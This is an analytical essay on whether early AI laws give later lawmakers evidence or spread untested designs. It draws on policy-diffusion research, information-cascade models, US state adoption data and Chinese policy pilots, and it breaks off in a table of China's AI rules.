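# Early AI Laws: Do They Give Later Lawmakers Evidence or Spread Untested Designs?

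## What counts as evidence from a law, and how a design becomes fixed

AI laws place duties on the people and companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most of them are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, and South Korea has also passed a comprehensive statute. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so many of its binding rules come from states and cities, including Colorado, Utah, California and New York City. Other governments must now decide whether to follow these first movers, the jurisdictions that pass a type of law before others do.

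People disagree about how early laws affect later lawmakers. The hopeful view is that the first jurisdictions to legislate run an experiment and others learn from the results, which is why Americans have called their states laboratories of democracy since the 1930s. The other view is that a law's text spreads faster than evidence of its effects, so legislators copy a template, meaning the structure and wording of another jurisdiction's law, before anyone has tested it.

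Both accounts depend on timing. A legislature can copy a law the day it is signed, but nobody can know the law's effects until it has applied for some time. In the first years of a new field, a legislator choosing a model to follow therefore has little to go on except the texts of laws and policies, which are easy to study. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), for example, compare the AI policies of eight jurisdictions provision by provision in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They state that their method measures what a policy offers on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

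### Four reasons to follow another government

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the spread of markets and democracy, take as their null hypothesis that each government decides alone, in response to its own conditions. They and others distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008) tested all four in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, using the antismoking rules of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

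Learning means copying another government's policy because of its results. For example, a city reads that smoking bans elsewhere cut smoking without driving away restaurant customers, and passes one. Emulation means copying a government because of its standing, as when a small city adopts a ban because the big city next door has one. Competition means acting for fear of losing business or money to a neighbour. American states, for instance, have had reason to hold down welfare benefits to avoid attracting claimants from less generous states. Pressure means responding to outside demands, as when states raised the drinking age under threat of losing federal highway money.

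Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference between learning and emulation with two childhood examples. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it has learned from a consequence. A child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is emulating the brother without looking at what happened to him.

Of the ways a law can spread, only learning requires evidence of the law's results. A government that emulates others needs to know who adopted the law, and a government under pressure needs to know the penalty for refusing. A government competing with others needs a good deal of information, but about what investors and firms will do, and Simmons and colleagues point out that a mere belief among investors is enough to start the competition. The Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms apply them everywhere or governments copy them, can therefore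 happen without anyone finding out whether the rules work.

The mechanisms are hard to tell apart from outside because all of them would produce more adoptions after a neighbour adopts. Similar wording does not identify the mechanism either. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use, warns that two instruments may look alike because they face the same administrative problem or draw on the same small vocabulary. Shared preferences can also look like learning, a difficulty DellaVigna and Kim (2022) encounter with their data on state laws in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*.

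The limited evidence suggests that learning plays a modest role in how policies spread. Shipan and Volden found traces of all four mechanisms. Emulation was the shortest-lived, and larger cities were better at learning than smaller ones. But they had chosen a case favorable to learning, since smoking bans turned out to work and few cities repealed them. In the conclusion to a book of studies on economic and political reform across countries, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation. They judge that learning in the textbook sense requires more information and inference than governments can manage.

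Shipan and Volden write that where success is hard to measure, policymakers may read wide adoption without repeal as a sign that a policy works. This shortcut is sensible for a rule that has been in force for twenty years, but if ten countries copied a rule within three years, an eleventh can learn almost nothing about its effects from the number of copies.

### Five conditions for usable evidence

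A law's record becomes usable evidence, information about its effects on which another legislature could reasonably act, when five conditions hold together.

1. The duties applied. Somebody had to obey the law, for long enough to change what they did. Shipan and Volden put the minimum in one line: policymakers "cannot learn about policies that have not yet been tried."
2. Outsiders could observe compliance. If a regulator or researcher cannot tell who obeyed, a disappointing result may mean a bad rule or a good rule that everybody ignored.
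3. Somebody recorded an outcome. This has to be the thing the legislature wanted to change, such as the number of people wrongly refused a loan. A count of the forms that companies filed measures compliance only.
4. There was something to compare it with: figures from before the law, or from a similar place without it. Otherwise a general trend looks like an effect.
5. Somebody published the result before others legislated. A good evaluation that appears after ten countries have copied the text can still help them amend it, but it played no part in their choice.

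Smoking bans come close to meeting all five. An inspector can see whether people are smoking in a restaurant. Health researchers recorded smoking rates and restaurant income, and the many cities without a ban could serve as the comparison. Adoption took a quarter of a century, so later cities had time to read the findings.

AI laws are harder to evaluate than cigarette laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice remains limited, and attributes this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Developers also hold information about training data and internal tests that outsiders cannot see. AI laws must therefore deliberately provide ways to observe compliance and record outcomes, which took almost no extra effort with cigarettes.

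Legislators elsewhere can still learn from a law that fails these strict conditions. They can see which definitions the lawyers fought over, which companies objected, and whether the sponsors kept their seats. Shipan and Volden count such political lessons as learning, but these lessons are about how to pass a law and don't show whether it does any good.

### Why sensible governments can copy a bad law

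Early copying can come from careful, rational decisions as well as from vanity or laziness. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen through an information cascade, in which later adopters rationally follow earlier ones and ignore their own information.

Suppose countries decide one after another whether to adopt the same law, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each country has a private signal, such as the verdict of its own experts, that is right 60% of the time. It can see what earlier countries chose but not what their experts told them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

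The first country follows its experts' advice, so the second can infer what that advice was. If the second country's experts agree, it makes the same choice. If they disagree, the two opinions cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both countries adopt the law, but the third country's experts call it bad. The probability of two adoptions in a row is 0.48 if the law is good and 0.28 if it is bad. The probability of an adverse report is 0.4 if the law is good and 0.6 if it is bad. Multiplying gives 0.192 for a good law and 0.168 for a bad one, so the law is still slightly more likely to be good, about 53 to 47. The third country therefore adopts it against its experts' advice, which is the right choice given what it knows.

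The third country would have adopted the design regardless of what its experts said, so the fourth learns nothing from its choice and reasons the same way, as does every later country. A hundred adoptions would then contain only the information behind the first two.

We can estimate how often this goes wrong by assuming that a law is bad and that each country has a 0.4 chance of a misleading favourable signal.

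| First two countries | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) | 0.28 |
| Both reject | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) | 0.48 |
| They split | the remainder | 0.24 |

If two countries split, their signals were opposite, so the third country is in the same position as the first and the process restarts. Eventually a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong answer is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. A country deciding alone on its own experts' word would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching one another lowers the error rate by only about three percentage points. If 25 countries had pooled their private signals and followed the majority, they would have been wrong about 15% of the time.

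Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten countries decide without starting one is below a tenth of a percent. If the first country has slightly better judgement than the rest, the second already defers to it, and every later country follows. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that countries from the third onward would be better off if the first were slightly less expert, because the second would then use its own judgement and add to what they know.

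Real governments differ from those in the model, mostly in ways that help. They publish committee reports and impact assessments, so others see some of their reasons as well as their choices. Also, a law that suits one country may not suit the next. The model is best read as showing what happens when governments know only that others have adopted a law.

Published results can end a cascade because it rests on so little information. Even a public signal weaker than a single country's private one can be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a queue of a thousand decision-makers whose private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public information, the thousandth has a 0.81 probability of being in the correct cascade. An average of one public release over the whole queue raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. They also cite a village in New Mexico where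 hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. Its use rose from no growers in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They could see the yield in a neighbour's field, but they needed a harvest or two to judge the taste.

Very noisy public evidence released before anyone has chosen can leave some later decision-makers worse off, because it makes the first decisions less informative. Once a cascade is under way, any public information is welcome.

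### How a design becomes fixed

An honest evaluation could correct a cascade, but it may not undo lock-in, in which a design persists because it has become hard to change, whether or not it works. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes the underlying process as increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it more attractive to continue and harder to turn back. He thinks politics is especially prone to this. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008) lists the reasons: politics depends on collective action, involves many institutions, lets those in power use their authority to gain more, and is complex and opaque, which makes mistakes hard to see.

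For a regulatory statute, the costs come from several places, most obviously compliance spending. American power companies fought the federal limits on mercury and other toxic emissions in court. E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* reports that they later asked the government to keep the limits, noting that every covered plant had complied and that the controls were installed and running. That argument has force whether or not the limits improved anyone's health much, and a firm that has already paid may also want its rivals to pay.

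New agencies bring staff and slow routines. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American agencies have come to draft their rules with imagined lawsuits in mind, so even routine rules take a long time. This leads to ossification, in which outdated rules stay in force because replacing them is so hard. Ossification is a bigger problem for detailed rules than for broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, because a court can apply a broad standard to new facts.

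Technical standards become more firmly fixed, because engineers build them into products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state, gives the internet as an example. The internet's first protocols served a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Courts convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the network became commercial it was too late to secure its foundations. This example is a technical design, not a statute, so it shows only how hard a standard can be to change once others have built on it.

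A law also creates interest groups that defend it, such as the auditors and consultants who sell compliance services. When countries copy a law, they create another obstacle to change, which no single legislature controls. Once ten countries share a template, a firm that works in all of them has one set of procedures, and it will resist the first country that wants to depart from the template, even for a better rule.

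Most of these costs build up after the duties start to apply, which is also when evidence starts to arrive. If a legislature waits for a full evaluation, the law may have gained defenders by then. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, are one attempt to solve this problem.

### When a law comes too early

A law is premature when its design rests on facts that soon change or that nobody yet has. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month while major legislation takes years. They point to rules that cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers, which these rules do not count. Researchers also still cannot reliably predict from tests before release how a model will behave in use,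 so a legislature that mandates a particular test may choose the wrong one.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The California report's account of the internet illustrates the second risk. Researchers had warned about security for years before the worm, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time while the design became fixed without their input. The report therefore favours early rules that mainly produce information, such as public disclosure by developers and reports of harmful incidents. These rules would also supply some of what the five conditions require.

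## Seven decades of US state laws: when states copy and when they learn

The phrase "laboratories of democracy" goes back to a 1932 dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. The court had struck down an Oklahoma law that restricted who could sell ice, and Brandeis argued that a single state could try out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That is true only while other states wait for the results, because states that copy a law in its first year take on the same risk as the state that wrote it.

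If states do work as laboratories, the historical record should show that successful laws spread further than failed ones. It should also show that states waited long enough to see a law's results before copying it, and that they gave those results more weight than who passed the law.

### What predicts that a state will adopt a law

The economists DellaVigna and Kim collected the dates on which the 48 contiguous states adopted 602 policies between the 1950s and 2020. They took 549 of the policies from a database compiled by political scientists and found the other 53 by searching 11,316 economics working papers for studies of state laws' effects. The laws cover subjects from abortion and guns to bicycle helmets and wills. The data show whether and when a state adopted a law, but not its wording, how strictly the state enforced it or whether the state later repealed it.

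States with more people or higher incomes were no more likely to go first. California started the most policies, but Connecticut was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. Among demographic traits, only a large urban population was clearly associated with starting policies. Since 1990, Republican-voting states have been more likely to start the laws that other Republican-voting states later adopt, and the same is true of Democratic-voting states. In the cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, deferring to the first mover makes sense if it has better judgement than the rest, but the state record gives followers little reason to assume that it does.

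For each year after a policy's first adoption, DellaVigna and Kim estimate the odds that each state without the policy adopts it. The odds depend on the policy's general popularity, the state's own traits, such as income, and whether similar states have adopted the policy more often than chance would produce. They measure similarity in four ways: distance, population and economy, the Republican share of the vote in the last two presidential elections, and party control of the state government.

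Suppose 16 of the 47 states other than Maine have adopted a policy. By chance, about five of them would be among the 15 states nearest to Maine. DellaVigna and Kim calculate the probability that chance would put fewer adopters among those 15 than there actually are, and subtract the probability that it would put more. If five nearby states have adopted the policy, the result is 0.38 − 0.37, or 0.01. If ten have, it is 0.998. The measure runs from −1, when far fewer similar states have adopted the policy than chance would predict, to 1, when far more have.

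The four measures share this scale, so their coefficients are directly comparable. A higher coefficient means that adoption by similar states raises the odds more.

| Similarity in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
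| Party control of government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The coefficients are changes in log odds. Suppose a state has a 5% probability of adopting a policy in a given year, about the recent average. If governments under the same party control go from adopting at the rate expected by chance to adopting in a cluster, the 2010s coefficient implies that the state's probability rises to about 9%. The 1990s coefficient implies a rise to about 6%. These figures apply to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. Where the parties share control, adoption by other divided governments does not predict whether a state will adopt.

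DellaVigna and Kim conclude that geographic proximity was the best predictor of policy adoption up to 2000, although the 1980s don't fit neatly, and that party alignment has been the best predictor since. Proximity still predicts adoption, and its coefficient was higher in the 2010s than in any earlier decade in the table. To illustrate the change, they simulate a policy that California introduces in 2000. The policy spreads mainly through the West under the 1990s coefficients, but under the 2010s coefficients it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

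Adoption has also become faster. Of the laws that first appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, 54% had reached ten or fewer states a decade later, compared with 33% of laws that first appeared after 2000, though DellaVigna and Kim could follow only 46 of the later laws for long enough. Most of the acceleration came from laws that reached 11 to 20 states in ten years. Laws that reached more than 20 did not become significantly more common. Evaluators therefore have less time to finish studying a law before the states most inclined to copy it have done so.

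### Learning or shared preferences

DellaVigna and Kim cannot observe learning directly, so they try to remove the other reasons why similar states pass the same laws, such as competition and shared preferences, and see what remains.

They measured how similar voters' policy opinions are between states, using two long-running national surveys and an index of other opinion measures. They used migration between states as a stand-in for the flow of information and, to some extent, competition. Only 33 states had enough survey responses. For the years since 2000, adding these controls cut the coefficient for distance from 0.22 to 0.09 and the one for presidential vote from 0.41 to 0.29. The coefficient for party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. So a good part of what looks like neighbours learning from each other reflects similar voters and movement between states, while the party effect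 does not come from voters' opinions, as far as surveys can capture them.

DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that states under the same party had come to share the same problems. Between the early 1980s and the late 2000s, politically similar states did not appear to become more alike in measures such as incomes, poverty rates and deaths from opioids.

They also followed the 118 cases between 1990 and 2020 in which one party gained full control of a state government that it had previously shared. Over the next four years, the yearly chance of adopting a law that leaned towards the governing party rose by about two percentage points compared with laws that leaned the other way, a large change given the average chance of 5%. The chance of adopting neutral laws did not rise. The 141 changes between 1950 and 1989 had no partisan effect.

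DellaVigna and Kim infer from this that state policies now probably match local preferences less well. Their main example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act. The federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterwards. Republican-voting states had a larger share of residents who stood to gain, yet many of these states refused the expansion or joined late. By contrast, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined the original Medicaid programme, which began in 1966. Twenty-six states joined within a year and 37 within two.

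One objection to this inference is that many voters in the states that refused the expansion may have opposed it on principle, so the refusal may have matched their preferences even if it didn't match their needs. The survey controls answer part of this objection, but questions about broad issues can miss what people think of a particular law. DellaVigna and Kim do not establish whether residents ended up worse off.

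The prediction that good laws spread further is harder to check because most of the 602 policies have no measured effect. Among the laws they drew from economics papers, DellaVigna and Kim separated those with good results from those with null, mixed or bad ones. Before 2000, party control did not predict the spread of either group. Since then it has predicted both about equally, with coefficients of 0.59 for the effective laws and 0.62 for the rest, so even laws with good results have spread along party lines. These coefficients don't show whether the effective laws reached more states.

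These evaluations appeared between 2012 and 2021, but half of the laws they studied had first passed by 1994. The evaluations came too late for most legislators to use, though some will have seen earlier studies.

States that follow their own party may still be learning. A Republican legislature may watch other Republican states because their results seem more relevant to it, and legislators may hear of those results through party channels that migration figures do not capture. States can also adopt similar laws without learning from one another. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared a model in which governments learn from one another with one in which each learns only from its own experience, and found that the two can produce similar patterns of adoption. As *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* explains, governments of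 the same party serve voters with similar interests, so they may try the same solution at the same time without having looked at each other.

### Cases in which success attracted followers

Adoption dates alone cannot show whether states copy or learn, so some researchers have looked at policies with measured results. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, examined changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. The study treats each pair of states in each year as a separate case, with one state as the possible copier and the other as the possible model. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Volden calls this emulation, but Shipan and Volden's later terms would class copying that depends on results as learning.

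The programme was well suited to learning because the states started at nearly the same time, under one federal law that Congress passed in 1997, and could all count the children who still lacked insurance. Even so, evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut a programme's costs than for changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did.

Politicians also differ over which results they learn from. Gilardi (2010) studied how governments decided whether to copy other countries' cuts in unemployment benefits. Right-wing governments were more likely to follow if experience abroad suggested that a government could make the cuts and still win re-election. Left-wing governments were less likely to follow if cuts seemed to go with higher unemployment.

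Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, tested whether ideology stops officials from even looking at other communities' policies. They ran two experiments within national surveys of US municipal officials. Each official read about another community's left-leaning policy on commercial zoning or home foreclosures and said whether they wanted to learn more. The researchers varied whether the text described the policy as a success or a failure, and whether Republicans or Democrats had adopted it.

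Liberal officials were more interested than conservative ones. When the text either called the policy a success or said that Republicans had tried it, conservatives became as interested as liberals who had read the neutral version. About two-thirds of the conservatives then wanted to learn more, Butler and colleagues report. Asking for more information in a survey takes almost no effort, so this shows that officials were willing to look at the policy, but not whether any of them would have changed a zoning rule.

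An official may treat the Republican label as a clue that the policy suits people with similar values, or may simply copy fellow party members. Butler and Pereira, in *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?*, point out a way to distinguish the two, since more information about a policy's advantages and drawbacks should make no difference to officials who are only copying.

### What officials do with research findings

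Two groups of researchers also recorded what governments did. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gained access to thousands of local leaders through Brazil's national confederation of municipalities.

In one experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own town. They could then bid tickets from a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the findings of one of four real studies. The average bid was worth about $36. Officials who saw a study for free moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards its result. They did not tend to favour findings that confirmed their views, although about a quarter of participants never changed their estimates.

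The officials were less good at judging the quality of evidence. A study in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130. Under simple assumptions, an ideal reader would have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. They also put no more weight on studies from developing countries than on American ones. Hjort and colleagues do not call this a mistake, since some officials may see their towns as closer to American conditions. Still, the finding should worry anyone who hopes lawmakers will discount results from places unlike their own.

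The larger experiment concerned an actual policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 conference and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind residents to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained studies that had found such letters raise payment, and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later and reached 81% of them.

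In the comparison group, 32% of towns used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points. The average gain among everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, was about four points. The attendance estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to 20 points.

Some mayors may have learned only that the letters exist, and a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. But a third of towns already sent reminders, and both mayors and tax officials had come to hold more accurate beliefs about their effect. Hjort and colleagues also chose a policy that is easy to adopt. The letters are cheap, raise money, offend few people and need only the mayor's decision.

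Results from the United States are less encouraging. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that designs small changes to official messages. A typical trial compared a standard letter about an unpaid fine with a simpler version. The new messages raised the rate of the desired response by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%. The cities had helped design the trials and had seen the results in their own population, so they didn't have to judge whether findings from elsewhere would apply to them.

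Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had used the tested message since the trial. Only 27% of the trials had led to adoption, and the results had little effect on whether a department adopted the message.

| Result of the trial | Trials after which the city kept the message | Share | Share experts predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
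| Positive, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |

Each row has so few trials that a moderate influence of evidence on adoption could go undetected. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but DellaVigna and colleagues cannot rule out chance.

DellaVigna and colleagues found a much larger difference between old and new messages. In 21 trials the researchers altered a letter or email that the city already sent, and the city kept the new version after 14 of them. In the other 52 they introduced a new message, and the city kept it after only 6. The gap also appears within single cities, and for emails as well as paper letters, so differences between cities and the cost of printing do not explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to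 organisational inertia. Changing the words of a routine letter takes little effort, but nobody has the job of sending a letter that existed only for an experiment. If the cities had adopted every message that worked, the targeted outcomes would have improved by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with the actual gain of 0.89.

They also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. Employees put attention from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

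The Brazilian and American results conflict less than they seem to. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had been told of a good result with mayors who had not. The American cities all had results, and the study there tested whether better results led to more adoption. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found that the information had a larger effect in towns that already sent some kind of message, although a different model could also explain this.

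### How far these conditions hold for AI rules

Results influenced decisions most clearly when officials could count the outcome soon after acting. States could count uninsured children, and a mayor could expect to see tax payments within the year. The outcomes that a law on AI in hiring targets, such as wrongful rejections, are harder to count, and nobody will have the figures unless the law requires someone to collect them. Rules meant to prevent rare disasters from the most capable models are even harder to evaluate, because a few years without a disaster are likely whether or not the rules work.

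It also helped when a change fitted an existing routine. Similarly, a legislature that extends a discrimination or consumer-protection law to AI, and leaves enforcement with the current agency, should find it easier to act on later findings than one that builds a separate regime. The analogy is loose, since lobbyists don't oppose reminder letters. But once an AI law has created its own routines, small corrections may be easier to make because they fit those routines. An employer's notice to job applicants about the use of AI is similar to the messages in the American trials, so a regulator could test different wordings and keep the best.

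Brazilian mayors could act alone on what they learned, but a state AI bill must usually pass two chambers and get past a governor, while companies with money at stake dispute the findings. Volden found that legislatures responded to success more than agencies did, which is encouraging, but states paid more attention to success when it came with lower costs. Most AI laws add duties and therefore costs.

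Party may matter less when there is evidence that a law worked. Butler and colleagues found that a report of a policy's success raised conservatives' interest as much as a Republican example did. Few AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to report success, so a legislator can see who passed another state's law but not what it achieved. A subject that is not partisan now may also become partisan. DellaVigna and Kim found that party did not affect the spread of state vaccination rules after 1980, but party control was an especially strong predictor of which states adopted COVID rules between 2019 and 2021.

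Even good evaluations need states with different rules to compare, and federal proposals to override state AI laws would reduce those differences. No one in the United States assigns states to try particular rules or decides in advance when to evaluate those rules, whereas China's central government can do both with its local pilots.

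## China: local policy pilots and AI rules issued step by step

Few governments have tested policies before national adoption as systematically as China's. Since the 1980s, ministries in Beijing have tried out most major reforms in selected provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to extend them. China also began to regulate AI early, but its internet regulator instead wrote national rules for one kind of AI at a time.

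### How a pilot runs

China's use of local policy pilots is older than the People's Republic. In the 1940s the Communist Party carried out land reform region by region because it could not manage the reform everywhere at once, and it adjusted the policy along the way. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, who led the economic reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, made local trials standard procedure. Officials call the method going "from point to surface".

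A pilot usually begins when a ministry publishes general guidelines. The ministry then assigns sites or invites volunteers. It typically chooses provinces, and their governments pick the cities or counties. Each city or county publishes its own plan for carrying out the policy. The ministry may add sites in later waves. If it judges the policy a success, it promotes some sites as models and issues a document extending the policy nationwide. If not, the pilot quietly stops expanding. Ministries rarely cancel a pilot outright. The average pilot lasts a little over two years.

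China began carbon trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide, in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and extended it nationwide in 2021. A scheme to insure farms against catastrophic losses started in 2017 and expanded to 14 provinces but no further.

### Richer places and extra effort

Wang and Yang (2025) compiled the fullest record of these pilots in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 pilots started by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54% became national policy. The data leave out local ideas that Beijing never endorsed, so every pilot in the record began with some central support. The detailed figures come from their 2021 working paper, and the journal article reports the same main findings.

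The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, says that pilot sites should be fairly representative. To test whether they were, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in pilot sites and other places in the year before each pilot. They compared cities and counties only with others in the same province. The pilot sites were richer on average in 80.7% of pilots, whereas fair selection would produce a figure near 50%. The gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of all pilots. Wang and Yang contrast this with the United States, where DellaVigna and Kim found only a limited skew of this kind among the states that went first.

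The skew toward richer places does not seem to be explained by their administrations being better able to test complicated policies properly. Pilots run by a single ministry were slightly more skewed than the more complicated ones that needed several. The skew was also larger where the central government had not announced a timetable for national rollout before the trial, and so had the most to learn from it.

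Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to careers and connections. Local leaders who take part in a successful pilot are 22% more likely to be promoted, while those who take part in a failed one see no such gain. Leaders with better promotion prospects take on more pilots. When someone who once worked in a province becomes a minister, the ministry places 29% more pilots there. Beijing also tends to avoid places with recent unrest.

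Local governments then work harder than usual to make the pilot succeed. They spend about 5% more on the relevant part of the budget during the pilot, and the increase is larger where the leader has more to gain from promotion. Places that adopt the policy only at national rollout do not increase their spending this way.

These biases would do less damage if the central government allowed for them. Wang and Yang tested whether it does by looking at windfalls unrelated to the policy on trial. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on terrain and national interest rates. If such a windfall doubled a pilot county's land revenue in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a change of local leader during a pilot raised career incentives by one standard deviation, the chance of national rollout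 rose by 7.1 points. In the journal article, Wang and Yang conclude that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" when it interprets the results.

### How the two biases add up

A hypothetical job-training grant creates 6 extra jobs per 1,000 residents in richer counties, where employers are looking for staff, and 2 in poorer ones. A quarter of counties are richer. The ministry runs a pilot in ten counties, eight of them richer, and the leaders of all ten add money and attention that create 2 more jobs per 1,000 residents.

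| | Richer counties | Poorer counties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, normal effort | 6 | 2 | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.0 |
| Pilot counties, normal effort | 6 | 2 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 |
| Pilot counties, extra effort | 8 | 4 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 |

The ministry expects 7.2 jobs and gets 3. The choice of counties accounts for 2.2 of the difference, and the pilot counties' extra effort accounts for the other 2. If the grant costs as much as 4 jobs are worth, the ministry will extend a policy that loses money nationally, although it would have paid off in the richer counties alone. Adjusting for the country's real mix of counties lowers the estimate only to 5, because every pilot county made the extra effort. A comparison group would not fix this either, since the example already assumes the ministry knows how many jobs these counties would have had without the grant.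 Regulatory sandboxes can mislead in the same way if only the best-prepared firms join.

Wang and Yang estimate the real gap by comparing pilot sites with the places that adopted the same policies at national rollout. The effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the later group. But growth was not the aim of every policy, so this figure is a rough guide to how much pilot results overstate a policy's effect. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to officials' behaviour. A city that makes it easier to start a firm can attract business from its neighbours, but it loses that advantage once every city does the same.

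Later waves of a pilot can correct for an unrepresentative first group. One long pilot let provinces manage county budgets directly, bypassing the cities. The first counties to join were much richer than average, but later waves brought in poorer ones, and by 2015 the pilot had covered 1,246 counties. Wang and Yang found that the richer counties gained from the change while the poorer ones did worse, and they calculate that extending it to every county would have produced no net benefit. The policy did not go national, though they do not show that this finding was the reason.

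### What pilots can teach without a reliable estimate

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann takes a more favourable view because he values pilots mainly for discovering policy options. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), he argues that reformers rarely know all the available policies, or even what they will want in the end, so their main task is to find out what works at an acceptable cost.

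Heilmann's chief example is the reform of state-owned companies. From the mid-1980s Beijing ran pilots that tried to change companies, bureaucracies and welfare provision together. These soon stalled, but officials learned from them what such a reform would cost and where it could go wrong. When the Soviet collapse, the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization later pushed the leadership into major decisions, it had years of trials to draw on. Heilmann contrasts this with the deadlock of Brezhnev's Soviet Union. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) also describes how successive pilots helped policymakers overcome the vested interests that opposed change.

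The two accounts are compatible. Wang and Yang state that they have not compared pilots with imposing untested policies nationally. A skewed pilot can also give good evidence that a policy doesn't work, because a policy that fails in a rich county with extra money and an ambitious leader will probably fail in an ordinary one. Success in such a county is much weaker evidence that the policy will work elsewhere.

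In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), Heilmann found that pilots worked well where the political elite could benefit from supporting new private and foreign businesses. They largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed both public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. Rules that protect people from harmful algorithms seem closer to social goods, while subsidies for AI companies belong with support for business.

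The system has also changed since most of these pilots began. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80% originated with local governments. After 2013 Beijing tightened control. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, and quick compliance began to improve an official's chances of promotion, while local innovation no longer did. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had ordered them to. In the first section's terms, pressure had replaced some of the learning.

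### AI rules for one technology at a time

China's AI rules date from this more centralised period. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued binding nationwide rules. Each covered a narrow set of systems, and the CAC reused the same registry from rule to rule, requiring companies to file information about their algorithms in it.

| Year | Measure | What it covers | Effect on the registry |
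|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Guiding opinions on algorithms | Internet services in general | Proposed the registry |
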